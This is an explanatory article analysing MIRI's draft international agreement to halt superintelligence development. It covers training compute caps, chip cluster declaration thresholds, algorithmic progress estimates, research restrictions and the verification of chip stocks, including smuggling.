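# Chip consolidation and training caps in MIRI's draft agreement on artificial superintelligence

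## What would the draft agreement require of countries and owners of AI chips?

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft international agreement to keep anyone from building it until people know how to do so safely, which the researchers think could take decades. Countries that joined would cap the computation used to train an AI model and bring all but small groups of AI chips into declared facilities open to inspectors. The draft illustrates what an agreement could look like. No government has adopted it, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, write that the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet. They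 call their numbers guesses that would need more study before going into a treaty.

### The authors and the versions of the text

MIRI is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. For most of its history it worked on alignment, the technical problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals people intend for it. Since summer 2023, according to its job advertisement for a *Technical Governance Team Manager*, it has focused on communication and governance. Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta wrote the draft agreement. According to a MIRI staff page, Scher works on ways to verify international agreements, Barnett is a physicist by training who studies how to evaluate AI models, and Abecassis was lead designer of the video game Teamfight Tactics before he began working on US-China competition.

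An earlier text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, came out with the September 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The draft treaty is on the book's website and acknowledges that its writers are "not well-versed in international law".

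The website's treaty and the November report have the same three training limits, the same exemption for small groups of chips and the same deadlines, but their institutions differ a good deal. The website's treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency under a council of fifteen, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and most decisions made by majority. The November report, by Scher and colleagues, would instead put the United States and China in charge.

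In April 2026 MIRI amended the definition of the chip clusters that countries must declare. In July 2026 the proceedings of a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) included the main report, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), without its appendices. The draft articles are in one of those appendices, so Scher and colleagues refer conference readers to the full paper online for the rules.

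### What the limits measure

The caps apply to training, in which computers adjust a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task is called inference. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* states that people could keep using the models they already have, including models whose training went far over the new limits.

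The draft agreement measures a training run by its number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Chips can calculate faster but less precisely by using fewer bits for each number, so people could disagree about what counts as one operation. Article II, which contains the definitions, resolves this by counting either the operations the chips performed or their equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher.

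The draft agreement measures chips by their speed, in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the speed of one NVIDIA H100, a widely used AI chip that performs 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. The agreement also uses Total Processing Performance, which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits, or 15,840 for a single H100. Sixteen H100s together also perform 15,840 trillion operations per second, but this is a coincidence, since one figure multiplies 990 by 16 bits and the other by 16 chips. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s, used efficiently in 8-bit arithmetic, would perform 10²² operations in about a week and 10²⁴ in about two years.

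The draft agreement focuses on chips because inspectors can count them, whereas the dangerous AI models it aims to prevent are files, which are easy to copy and hide. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and developers of leading models need thousands. Very few companies can make AI chips. MIRI's *Summary* notes that NVIDIA designs most of them and that TSMC of Taiwan fabricates them on machines that only ASML produces. Article VIII would also restrict research into better training methods, since a better method lets a developer reach the same capability with less computation and so fewer chips.

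### Who would run it

An Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its first members would be the United States and China, and every decision to act would need consensus, so each would have a veto. The council would set policy and the budget, approve inspections of suspected sites and appoint the head of the technical agency. It could admit more members, or invite other countries to its discussions and show them sensitive information without giving them a vote.

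The agency is the Coalition Technical Body, led by a Director-General who would serve a four-year term, renewable once. Its staff would track chips, check what owners do with them, police the research restrictions and propose changes to the thresholds. If delay would endanger security, the Director-General could immediately change a training limit or the size of an exempt chip cluster. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

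Other countries would get little say over the rules, but they would have a strong reason to sign. Under Article I, only parties to the agreement may own or operate AI chips that could lead to ASI if unsupervised, and Article VI adds a presumption against selling AI chips to non-parties. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China disputes its status. MIRI suggests that Taiwan declare itself bound by the agreement's principles without becoming a party, as it does now with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

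### Article IV: training

The draft agreement defines a training run as any process that optimizes a model's parameters, including the first large run that produces a model, fine-tuning on a narrower task, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It would ban training above the Strict Threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. For post-training, meaning further training after a model's first large run, the limit would be 10²³ FLOP. Runs below these limits but above the Monitored Threshold of 10²² FLOP would need approval and monitoring.

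| Computation in the run | First training of a new model | Post-training, and any training of a model older than the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²³ FLOP | Report, approval, monitoring | Report, approval, monitoring |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report, approval, monitoring | Prohibited |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited | Prohibited |

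Scher and colleagues explain the lower post-training limit as a way to stop people from making large modifications to powerful existing models. As worded, it also covers the post-training of small new models. The limit also seems too loose in one respect, because neither Article II nor Article IV has a rule for adding up several runs on the same model. A developer could stay under the ceiling on each run and exceed it in total. Inspectors would have to catch this when they approve runs, which they could do only for runs above 10²² FLOP.

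Before a company trains a model with 10²³ FLOP, for example, its government must send the Coalition Technical Body a report with all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total computation. Agency staff may read the data only under supervision and with their access logged, either at the training site or through a secure channel. If the company withholds too much, the agency can refuse the run for that reason alone. The two sides also agree in advance on small changes the company may make during training, and the company reports each one as it makes it.

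Training cannot begin until representatives of both the United States and China, physically present at the facility, have approved it in writing. Either side can refuse or demand changes. This applies wherever the facility is, so a French or Indian laboratory with a medium-sized project would need approval from both countries' inspectors. Under the treaty on the book's website, thirty days without a reply from the agency would count as approval, unless the agency gave notice that it needed longer. The draft agreement reverses that default, so the United States and China can each block any such run in the world by doing nothing.

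The inspectors also check the code against a list of permitted methods, the AI Technique Whitelist. MIRI expects the list to include only methods that existed before the agreement, so a novel algorithm in a declared run would be evidence of forbidden research. The website's treaty has no such list.

Once a training run has started, the agency can ask for checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, and for the finished model. If it sees "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", it can pause that run or a whole class of runs until it judges it safe to continue. Inspectors may not take data or storage devices out of the building, but the agency passes information about declared runs to the American and Chinese governments. Under the website's treaty, the agency would keep such information to itself unless it found a violation, so the newer text gives companies' trade secrets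 less protection.

The agency may exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work that the Director-General considers safe, but either council member can veto an exemption. An exempt project could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, or could expect routine approval for a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Under Article II, anyone who develops AI without authorization and over the limits is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence.

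### Article V: chips

Each country would have 120 days after the agreement takes effect to find every covered chip cluster on its territory (defined below), move it into a declared facility and give the Coalition Technical Body a register of the chips. The register lists the chips' location, type and number, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. Countries must update it at least every 90 days. Facilities must be few enough to monitor and easy enough to reach. The suggested standard is that an inspection team can get to any cluster within twelve hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. If the Coalition Technical Body thinks the chips are still too scattered, it can require the country to concentrate them further.

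The 120-day deadline looks tight. Scher and colleagues expect governments to locate the large data centres within days or weeks, but they concede that moving chips could take longer, because the receiving sites may first have to build more capacity. Article V does not allow extra time for this. Their notes suggest a possible staged timetable, in which countries would declare centres above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days and those above 10,000 in the following thirty, but they think stages would give a dishonest state more opportunity to hide chips.

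After the first count, the draft agreement requires a country to give the agency at least 14 days' notice of any planned chip transfer, at home or abroad, and to wait for its approval. Inspectors may watch the move. Emergency transfers for safety or security can go ahead with notice as soon as practicable. A broken or surplus chip counts as working until the agency certifies that it has been destroyed under supervision and by an approved method. Selling salvaged parts requires specific permission.

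The state would not take ownership of the chips. A large data centre could stay where it is, in private hands, as long as it accepted monitoring and did only permitted work, such as running older models. The owner of a small cluster might have to move the chips into somebody else's data centre and use them over the network. Scher and colleagues don't consider this very burdensome, since cloud computing customers already work that way. That is reasonable for a start-up that rents most of its computing anyway, but less so for a laboratory that bought its own machines to keep its data in the building.

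The obligations fall on states, which would have to pass them on to owners through domestic law. The United States did this for the Chemical Weapons Convention with an implementing act in 1998. For chips, one possible route MIRI mentions is eminent domain, the American government's power to take private property for public use if it pays compensation. So a government could take some chips, even though the agreement does not require it to. Under Article VII, a set of chips would also have to be switched off if the agency cannot establish what the chips are doing.

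### Which clusters count

Everything in Article V depends on the term "covered chip cluster". In the November 2025 text this is any set of AI chips, or any networked cluster, with a combined capacity greater than 16 H100-equivalents. Chips form a networked cluster if they meet any one of these conditions:

- they are in the same physical location;
- the connections between the separate machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second;
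- they are networked to perform workloads together, at whatever speed.

The phrase "any set of AI chips" is loosely drafted. Read literally, it would cover seventeen unconnected H100s in seventeen cities. Article V suggests a narrower meaning, because it lets smaller stocks remain outside declared facilities as long as nobody combines them, links them into a covered cluster, rotates them among sites to defeat monitoring, or uses them for prohibited training. It also bans splitting up a covered cluster to escape the rule.

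H100s commonly come in servers of eight. Two such servers make exactly 16 H100-equivalents, which is not greater than 16, so their owner does not have to declare them. (Article V describes the exempt stock as less than 16, but the definition is worded more clearly.) A third server in the same building brings the total to 24, and all three fall under the rule. MIRI gives this case as an example of a covered cluster, without mentioning whether the servers are cabled together or who owns them. On that reading, two companies that each keep two servers in the same building would together have a covered cluster. MIRI's other examples include every supercomputer and NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, a single system with 72 chips. Few individuals own this much hardware, but universities do, and MIRI compares the 16-chip limit to the cluster of a well-funded university lab.

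The original definition was based only on speed. MIRI added a memory limit on 9 April 2026 in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*. A cluster now also counts if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory (the fast memory attached to AI chips), which is the total for sixteen H100s with 80 gigabytes each. MIRI made the change because it found that the original definition left too much room for training spread over many small sites.

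The amended definition changes nothing for an owner of sixteen H100s, since two eight-chip servers are also exactly at the memory limit. It does affect owners of the H200, a later NVIDIA chip. NVIDIA lists the H200 at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but that figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips part of the arithmetic and doubles the nominal speed. The draft's unit excludes sparsity. Without it, the H200 performs about 990 trillion operations per second, the same as an H100, so sixteen H200s are exactly 16 H100-equivalents and were exempt under the original rule. But each H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so sixteen have 2,256, well over the limit, and their owner would have to declare them under the amended definition. In June 2026 the book's website still had the older wording in *Article II* of its treaty, which would exempt the same sixteen chips.

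## Why were these limits chosen, and what happens to them as algorithms improve?

The chip limit and the training caps are linked because Scher and colleagues wanted an exempt set of chips to be too slow to finish a prohibited training run in any practical time. In 8-bit arithmetic, an H100 performs 1,980 trillion operations per second, twice its 16-bit speed. Chips spend part of any training run waiting for data, so Scher and colleagues assume 50 percent of top speed, which they call "realistic but optimistic". Sixteen H100s then perform 16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 operations per second, or about 1.58 × 10¹⁶. At that rate, they take 7.3 days to reach the Monitored Threshold of 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the Strict Threshold of 10²⁴.

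The chip threshold matches the post-training limit less closely. Sixteen H100s, which nobody has to declare, would take 73 days to reach 10²³ FLOP, the limit for further training of an existing model. Someone who downloaded a powerful model could keep training it on those chips past the limit. This would be illegal, but there would be no inspectors on site.

Scher and colleagues also chose 16 H100-equivalents for practical reasons. Few individuals have $500,000 worth of chips, and nobody would reach the limit by hoarding old games consoles. A lower limit would leave less room for illegal training, but small sets of chips are much harder to find than large data centres. They mention 8 as a possible later limit.

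### The caps and actual models

Nobody knows how much training computation it takes to produce a dangerous AI. Scher and colleagues therefore set the Strict Threshold below the level at which they expected danger from the algorithms of 2025, with some margin for better algorithms. The threshold was also below the computation used to train some existing models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as one precedent for setting limits below existing levels, since it forced the United States and other powers to scrap dozens of warships.

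By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models were above the cap, and developers had released many of them for anyone to download. No treaty could recall those copies, so the draft agreement limits their post-training instead. The Monitored Threshold of 10²² is high enough that a hobbyist would not cross it by accident, and models of that size have so far seemed harmless.

Training the largest models now takes several hundred times as much computation as the cap allows. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) gives a rough figure of 3 × 10²⁶ for the leading runs of 2026. Sixteen H100s would need about a thousand years to repeat Grok 4's training. Developers rarely publish these numbers, so there may be larger runs that outsiders don't know about.

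But training with 10²⁴ FLOP now produces a much more capable model than it used to. Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba in a December 2025 analysis, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Qwen3-30B-A3B took roughly 8 × 10²³ FLOP to train, which is under the cap. It beat Qwen2.5-72B, which was only seven and a half months older and had used about ten times as much computation.

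DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, took 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. It scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, on which GPT-4 scores 21.5. Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026 some developer would reach a score of 65 with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, while a sceptical commenter predicted 3 × 10²³. If either forecast was roughly right, a training run within the cap can now produce a better model than DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, though still one well behind the leading models of late 2026.

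### How fast algorithms improve

Algorithmic progress lets a developer reach a given capability with less computation, through better training methods or better data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares two models trained with about the same amount of computation. The 2025 model gpt-oss-20b does far better on a test of general knowledge than GPT-3, from 2020.

The draft agreement relies on a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. Their data ran from 2012 to 2023 and covered only pre-training, a model's first large training run. Some later figures are close to theirs. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, lists three estimates of about three- or fourfold, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold.

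Other estimates are much higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates about sixfold, a figure that *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also cites. The best guess in Epoch AI's newsletter is tenfold, with an 80 percent range from 2 to 50. Scher calculated 16-fold or about 60-fold, depending on how the data are averaged, and settled on an overall guess of 20-fold, with an 80 percent range from 2 to 200. Barnett cites a range from 3 to 60 in *The Closing Window* (2026). Scher and Barnett, who both helped write the draft, now take seriously rates far above the one it gives.

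Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Scher measured catch-up, meaning how quickly developers can match an existing capability with less computation. Catch-up may well be faster than progress at the frontier, because developers can copy published methods and train a small model on the answers of a large one (distillation). For an agreement that freezes the frontier, catch-up seems the more relevant rate, at least at first, because large existing models would remain available to learn from. But distillation requires a large model that already exists, so it helps less in going beyond what existed when the agreement began.

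The data are also thin. Scher grouped models by benchmark score, picked out those that had reached each score with record-low computation, and fitted a line through them. Depending on the score, the estimated fall in computation ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold per year. The sceptical commenter suspected that two unusually wasteful models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had inflated the result. When Scher removed both, the average dropped from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The commenter then withdrew the claim.

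Two other criticisms are harder to dismiss. Developers increasingly train models for the benchmarks themselves, and newer "reasoning" models do more of their computing while they answer, which a count of training operations leaves out. But the commenter still agreed that threefold was too low for catch-up. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used a similar method as a check and found a median of about tenfold, but called the method "quite unreliable". Threefold now looks low for the draft's purposes, and nobody has a precise figure to replace it.

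### What this would do to the limits

Suppose progress continued at the same rate under the agreement. To keep the strongest permitted model from becoming more capable, the agency would have to lower the cap as fast as the computation requirement fell. At threefold a year, 10²⁴ FLOP becomes 3.3 × 10²³ after one year and 1.1 × 10²³ after two. The chip limit would have to shrink at the same rate, and would reach a single H100 in about two and a half years. Faster progress leaves much less time:

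| Yearly fall in computation needed | 10²⁴ cap after one year | After two years | Time for the limit to fall from 16 chips to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10²³ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 30 months |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10²³ | 2.8 × 10²² | 19 months |
| 10-fold | 1.0 × 10²³ | 1.0 × 10²² | 14 months |
| 20-fold | 5.0 × 10²² | 2.5 × 10²¹ | 11 months |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10²² | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | 8 months |

MIRI estimates that an H100 is three to ten times as powerful as most consumer PCs. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the limit would reach ordinary home computers one or two years after it reached a single H100. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. The table shows how quickly progress would use up the safety margin built into the limits. Because the size of that margin is unknown, the table does not show when home computers could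 train a dangerous AI.

A halt might slow algorithmic progress even without a ban on research. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues compared older and newer training methods. They attribute 72 percent of the measured gains (on a logarithmic scale) to the switch from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes save more computation in larger runs, so some of the gains that seemed to come from new ideas came from companies applying old ideas in larger runs. Under a cap, companies could not keep increasing the size of their runs.

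This is encouraging for the draft agreement, but the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the figures for large runs are extrapolated from there by a factor of 100,000. Epoch AI's newsletter also attributes much of the recent improvement to better training data, and a cap on computation doesn't prevent anyone from improving data.

Scher and colleagues worry more about sudden advances than about the steady trend. They cite Ho and colleagues' estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate. After another advance of that size, a permitted run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what had previously taken 7.2 × 10²⁴, and sixteen exempt chips could do the work of 115. The agency could see a steady trend shrinking its margin and respond, but a developer might be using a new method before the agency knew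 it existed. An approach to AI outside today's deep learning could be worse still, because it might need so little computation that the caps would not matter.

### Who can change the limits

The draft agreement has no fixed schedule for lowering the caps each year, so they stay where they are until somebody changes them. The threefold figure appears in the argument for restricting research and does not set a yearly reduction in the caps.

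A change to the limits would normally start with tests of models from declared training runs, which Article XIII lets the Coalition Technical Body conduct. If training within the limits has begun to produce worrying capabilities, the agency can propose a lower cap or a smaller exempt cluster. In an emergency, the Director-General can impose either change for thirty days. The United States or China can block any lasting change. A review conference would also meet every three years, an interval that Scher and colleagues concede may be too long.

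MIRI presents the consensus requirement as a protection against pressure to loosen the rules. The requirement works less well when the rules need tightening. If algorithms improve, a fixed cap becomes weaker every year, so a country that wanted looser rules would only have to veto tighter ones.

The agency would also learn little from the tests about methods developed in secret, because the tests cover declared runs, and declared runs above 10²² FLOP may use only whitelisted methods. Article V gives countries 120 days from the agreement's start to move their chips, but sets no deadline for clusters that come under the rule later because the chip limit is lowered. A thirty-day emergency order lowering the limit could expire before most owners had moved any chips.

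### Restrictions on research

Since nobody could keep lowering the limits for long, the draft agreement would also restrict the research that makes lower limits necessary. Article VIII covers four kinds of work:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its capabilities or dramatically cut the computation it needs;
- methods for training across scattered sites or for evading the caps;
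- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

A division of the Coalition Technical Body would sort this work into controlled research, which governments must monitor and open to review, and prohibited research, which they must prevent. Countries could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research. The article exempts work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks, as long as the work does not advance general abilities.

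Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but argue that AI improves through both computation and algorithms, so limiting only one would let capabilities keep rising through the other. They hope the ban would do negligible damage outside AI, but admit that it may have to be fairly broad within it. The ban's boundary would be hard to draw. For example, Article VIII exempts research focused on scientific discovery, but a better way to train a chemistry model may also work better for a general one.

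A ban on publishing could also face a constitutional challenge in the United States. The draft's closest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which some nuclear information is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. A 1979 case about a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb might have led the Supreme Court to rule on whether this violates free speech, but the government dropped the case.

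Article IX would enforce the ban by having each country set up or empower an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in related fields and penalises violations. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because they estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier development. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice a large secret project, but are less confident that they would notice a handful of people pursuing a different approach on ordinary hardware.

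Barnett adds that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that governments may not let inspectors into classified programmes. Restrictions on people would also matter far less if AI systems could do the research themselves, which has already begun to happen. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) notes that AI companies report faster research from using their own models. It also simulates whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no additional chips or human researchers, and in 49 percent of the simulations it did. The model leaves out any bottleneck in training computation, which the draft agreement would impose, so the result does not show that the caps would fail. But interviews with human researchers are a weaker safeguard in late 2026 than they were when the draft came out.

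### Is computation a good measure of danger?

Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between computation and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, for compute thresholds to work well. Later models have strengthened this argument. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was very large, but in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, published by the news site Transformer, an Epoch AI analyst says he believes OpenAI thought it was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. GPT-5 then broke the pattern of each GPT model using about a hundred times the computation of the last. Reasoning models gain ability by working longer on each answer, which doesn't add to the computation used in training.

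Scher and colleagues acknowledge the debate over thresholds but call a full discussion out of scope. They treat computation as the available proxy and address its faults by setting the cap low, testing the models trained under it and restricting research. This deals well with a large model that turns out to be harmless, because the world loses a useful product and they accept that loss. It deals less well with a small model that turns out to be dangerous, because a run below 10²² FLOP needs no approval and its developer doesn't have to submit the model for testing.

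Barnett says the caps work only if dangerous models need large, monitored clusters to train and models below the cap are safe. Longer reasoning threatens the second condition, since a permitted model might become dangerous if it ran for long enough. Barnett's partial answer is that running it that long may take so many chips that only clusters already under monitoring could do it. MIRI thought the agreement would probably be sufficient if countries adopted it soon, but warned that the technical situation could deteriorate if they waited.

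## Could each side check that the others were complying?

The draft agreement assumes that the United States and China would not trust each other, so each would need its own evidence that the other was complying. That involves three tasks: finding existing AI chips, tracking new ones from the factory, and checking what the chips in declared facilities are doing. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the work the same way and compares eight proposals, including MIRI's. It concludes that finding hidden chips is the task most likely to become impossible as the number of chips needed for dangerous AI falls.

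### Finding the chips that already exist

Very large sites are easy to find. One H100 draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home, so a data centre with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much power as a small city. Its transmission lines are visible in public satellite images. Scher and colleagues expect satellites to reveal sites above about 10,000 H100-equivalents from their size, substations and heat. Satellite images help less at 1,000 chips, and Scher and colleagues do not count on electricity data at that size.

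Appendix D of the draft would require owners of smaller clusters to report their chips. Authorities would compare the reports with the sales records of chip designers, server makers and distributors, interview the technicians who build and run data centres, and send inspectors to suspicious sites. They could also buy chips, or offer owners cheap electricity in a monitored facility. For the smallest clusters, they would also use police work, such as sting operations against illegal dealers.

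The appendix has a timetable for all this:

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | On the register by | Most useful methods for domestic authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Reporting, satellites, sales records, inspections, interviews |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Reporting, satellites, sales records, inspections, interviews |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Reporting, sales records, inspections, interviews |
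| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Reporting, inspections, interviews, purchases, police work |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Reporting, purchases, police work |
| 1 | 32 years | Never | None |

Except for the very largest clusters, the deadlines closely follow the second column, so authorities would register a cluster at about the time it could first finish a run at the Strict Threshold. That makes sense for the main cap, but the limit on further training of existing models is ten times lower. A cluster of 100 chips could reach that lower limit in twelve days but might not be registered until day 100.

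Appendix D also allows two years for clusters of between 16 and 100 chips, which conflicts with Article V, where a 120-day deadline applies even to clusters of 17. The two could be reconciled if owners reported within the first hundred days, as expected in Appendix D, and authorities spent the rest of the two years looking for those who had not. But Article V makes the country responsible for locating the clusters, so on a literal reading many honest governments would be in breach by the fifth month. A later deadline for small clusters would fix this.

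Scher and colleagues are not very worried that most clusters would take a long time to register, because most chips are in a few large facilities that could be registered quickly. Ownership figures in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* support this view, with five American companies holding about 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner, but only 15 percent of them to a specific facility. Epoch AI looked only for large sites and used public sources, so governments that can demand records should do much better. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten expect roughly a million chips to remain unaccounted for.

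A million chips would be only about 5 percent of the total, but Scher and colleagues argue that the absolute number matters more than the share, and the arithmetic supports them. At their assumed efficiency, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s would pass the Strict Threshold in little more than a day, though it would need about 19 months to match the compute used to train Grok 4.

Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software examining satellite images recognised every data centre drawing more than 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 H100s, but missed all four of the smaller ones. They could not rule out that a state actively concealing a site could hide 10,000 to 100,000 chips there. They acknowledge that their 10,000-chip figure rests on a single analysis of public data, and that intelligence agencies may be able to see more.

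### Smuggled chips

Because of smuggling to evade American export controls, many chips are already not where sales records place them. Scher and colleagues estimated that smugglers had taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, gave a median estimate of about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI reached this figure by combining two estimates. The first, with a median of 530,000, adds up the publicly alleged cases, which come to nearly 300,000, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The second, with a median of 700,000, multiplies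 the number of dealers in China by their likely sales. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected, which Epoch AI puts at anywhere from 10 to 80 percent.

Newer evidence makes the draft's range look somewhat low at both ends. In September 2026 Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people in August over 130 servers with advanced NVIDIA chips and described a senior NVIDIA manager as the central figure, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* covers an arrest in the United States over another alleged scheme.

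The Chinese government could probably find many of these chips if it wanted to. Epoch AI notes that selling them is legal inside China, so their owners had reason to hide them from American officials but much less reason to hide them from Beijing. The United States may have more trouble judging whether China's declared total is complete, because outsiders don't have a precise figure to compare it with. The newsletter ChinaTalk, in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, estimates China's computing power at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range from 1.8 million to 4.8 million, including capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad.

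### Tracking new chips

Article VI would have the Coalition Technical Body track every new AI chip from fabrication through testing, packaging and sale to its installation in a declared facility. Any factory that the body could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The Executive Council could also cap the world's yearly output, so that no country could stockpile chips and then leave the agreement.

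Checking compliance looks feasible because AI chips depend on so few companies, above all NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML. TSMC has about 90 percent of the market for the most advanced logic chips, and Scher and colleagues believe that only two or three of its plants can run the process used to make most AI chips. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce in quantity. Inspectors could therefore count memory and processors separately and see whether the numbers matched.

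Members could normally buy chips from one another, since the presumption against sales applies only to non-members. Sales of the machines that make chips would need the consent of both the United States and China, even between members, because a factory can keep producing chips for many years, while each chip is useful for only a few. Scher and colleagues worry that a country could join, build up its own chip industry and then withdraw.

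China already has such an industry, though it is still small, and Scher and colleagues mention it only briefly. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing capacity as NVIDIA in 2026, and that the figure could fall to around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

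In late 2026 the bottleneck still holds, and a country outside the agreement would struggle to equip itself with AI chips. Chinese production matters more for verification between the two leading members, the United States and China. The United States could learn a lot about TSMC's output without China's help, but it would need access to Chinese factories to count Huawei's chips. The agreement might also weaken the bottleneck, since a member in good standing could buy foreign memory more easily than China can today.

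Some tools for tracking chips after a sale already exist. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate physical inspection as established and highly effective, and video inspection as moderately effective. They also recommend estimating a chip's location from how long it takes to answer trusted servers at known locations. They rate this method as highly effective too, but nobody yet uses it to enforce export controls, and it reveals little while a chip is in transit or in a warehouse.

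Avellar and Grunewald think governments could introduce all their methods within about a year, and they suggest using export controls as a trial run for a future AI agreement. Enforcement of those controls has not gone well so far. The American agency responsible for it has a small budget and outdated technology, and many of its licence holders do not have to keep inventories of the chips on site. In a 2026 indictment, prosecutors allege that smugglers linked to the server maker Super Micro deceived inspectors during a visit. The agency enforcing MIRI's agreement would need far more staff than the American agency has.

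### Establishing what declared chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to distinguish permitted work, such as answering users' questions with an old model, from prohibited training. Article VII lists several ways to do this:

- inspectors and tamper-proof cameras inside the facility;
- sensors that measure power use, heat and network traffic;
- monitoring functions built into the chips, including a remote off switch;
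- declarations by the operator of what the chips have been doing, some of which the agency would check by running the same work again.

The agency could also limit the speed of the connections between chips. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections than inference does, so chips on slow cables can run a model but cannot practically train a large one. This is attractive because inspectors can check a cable more easily than a program.

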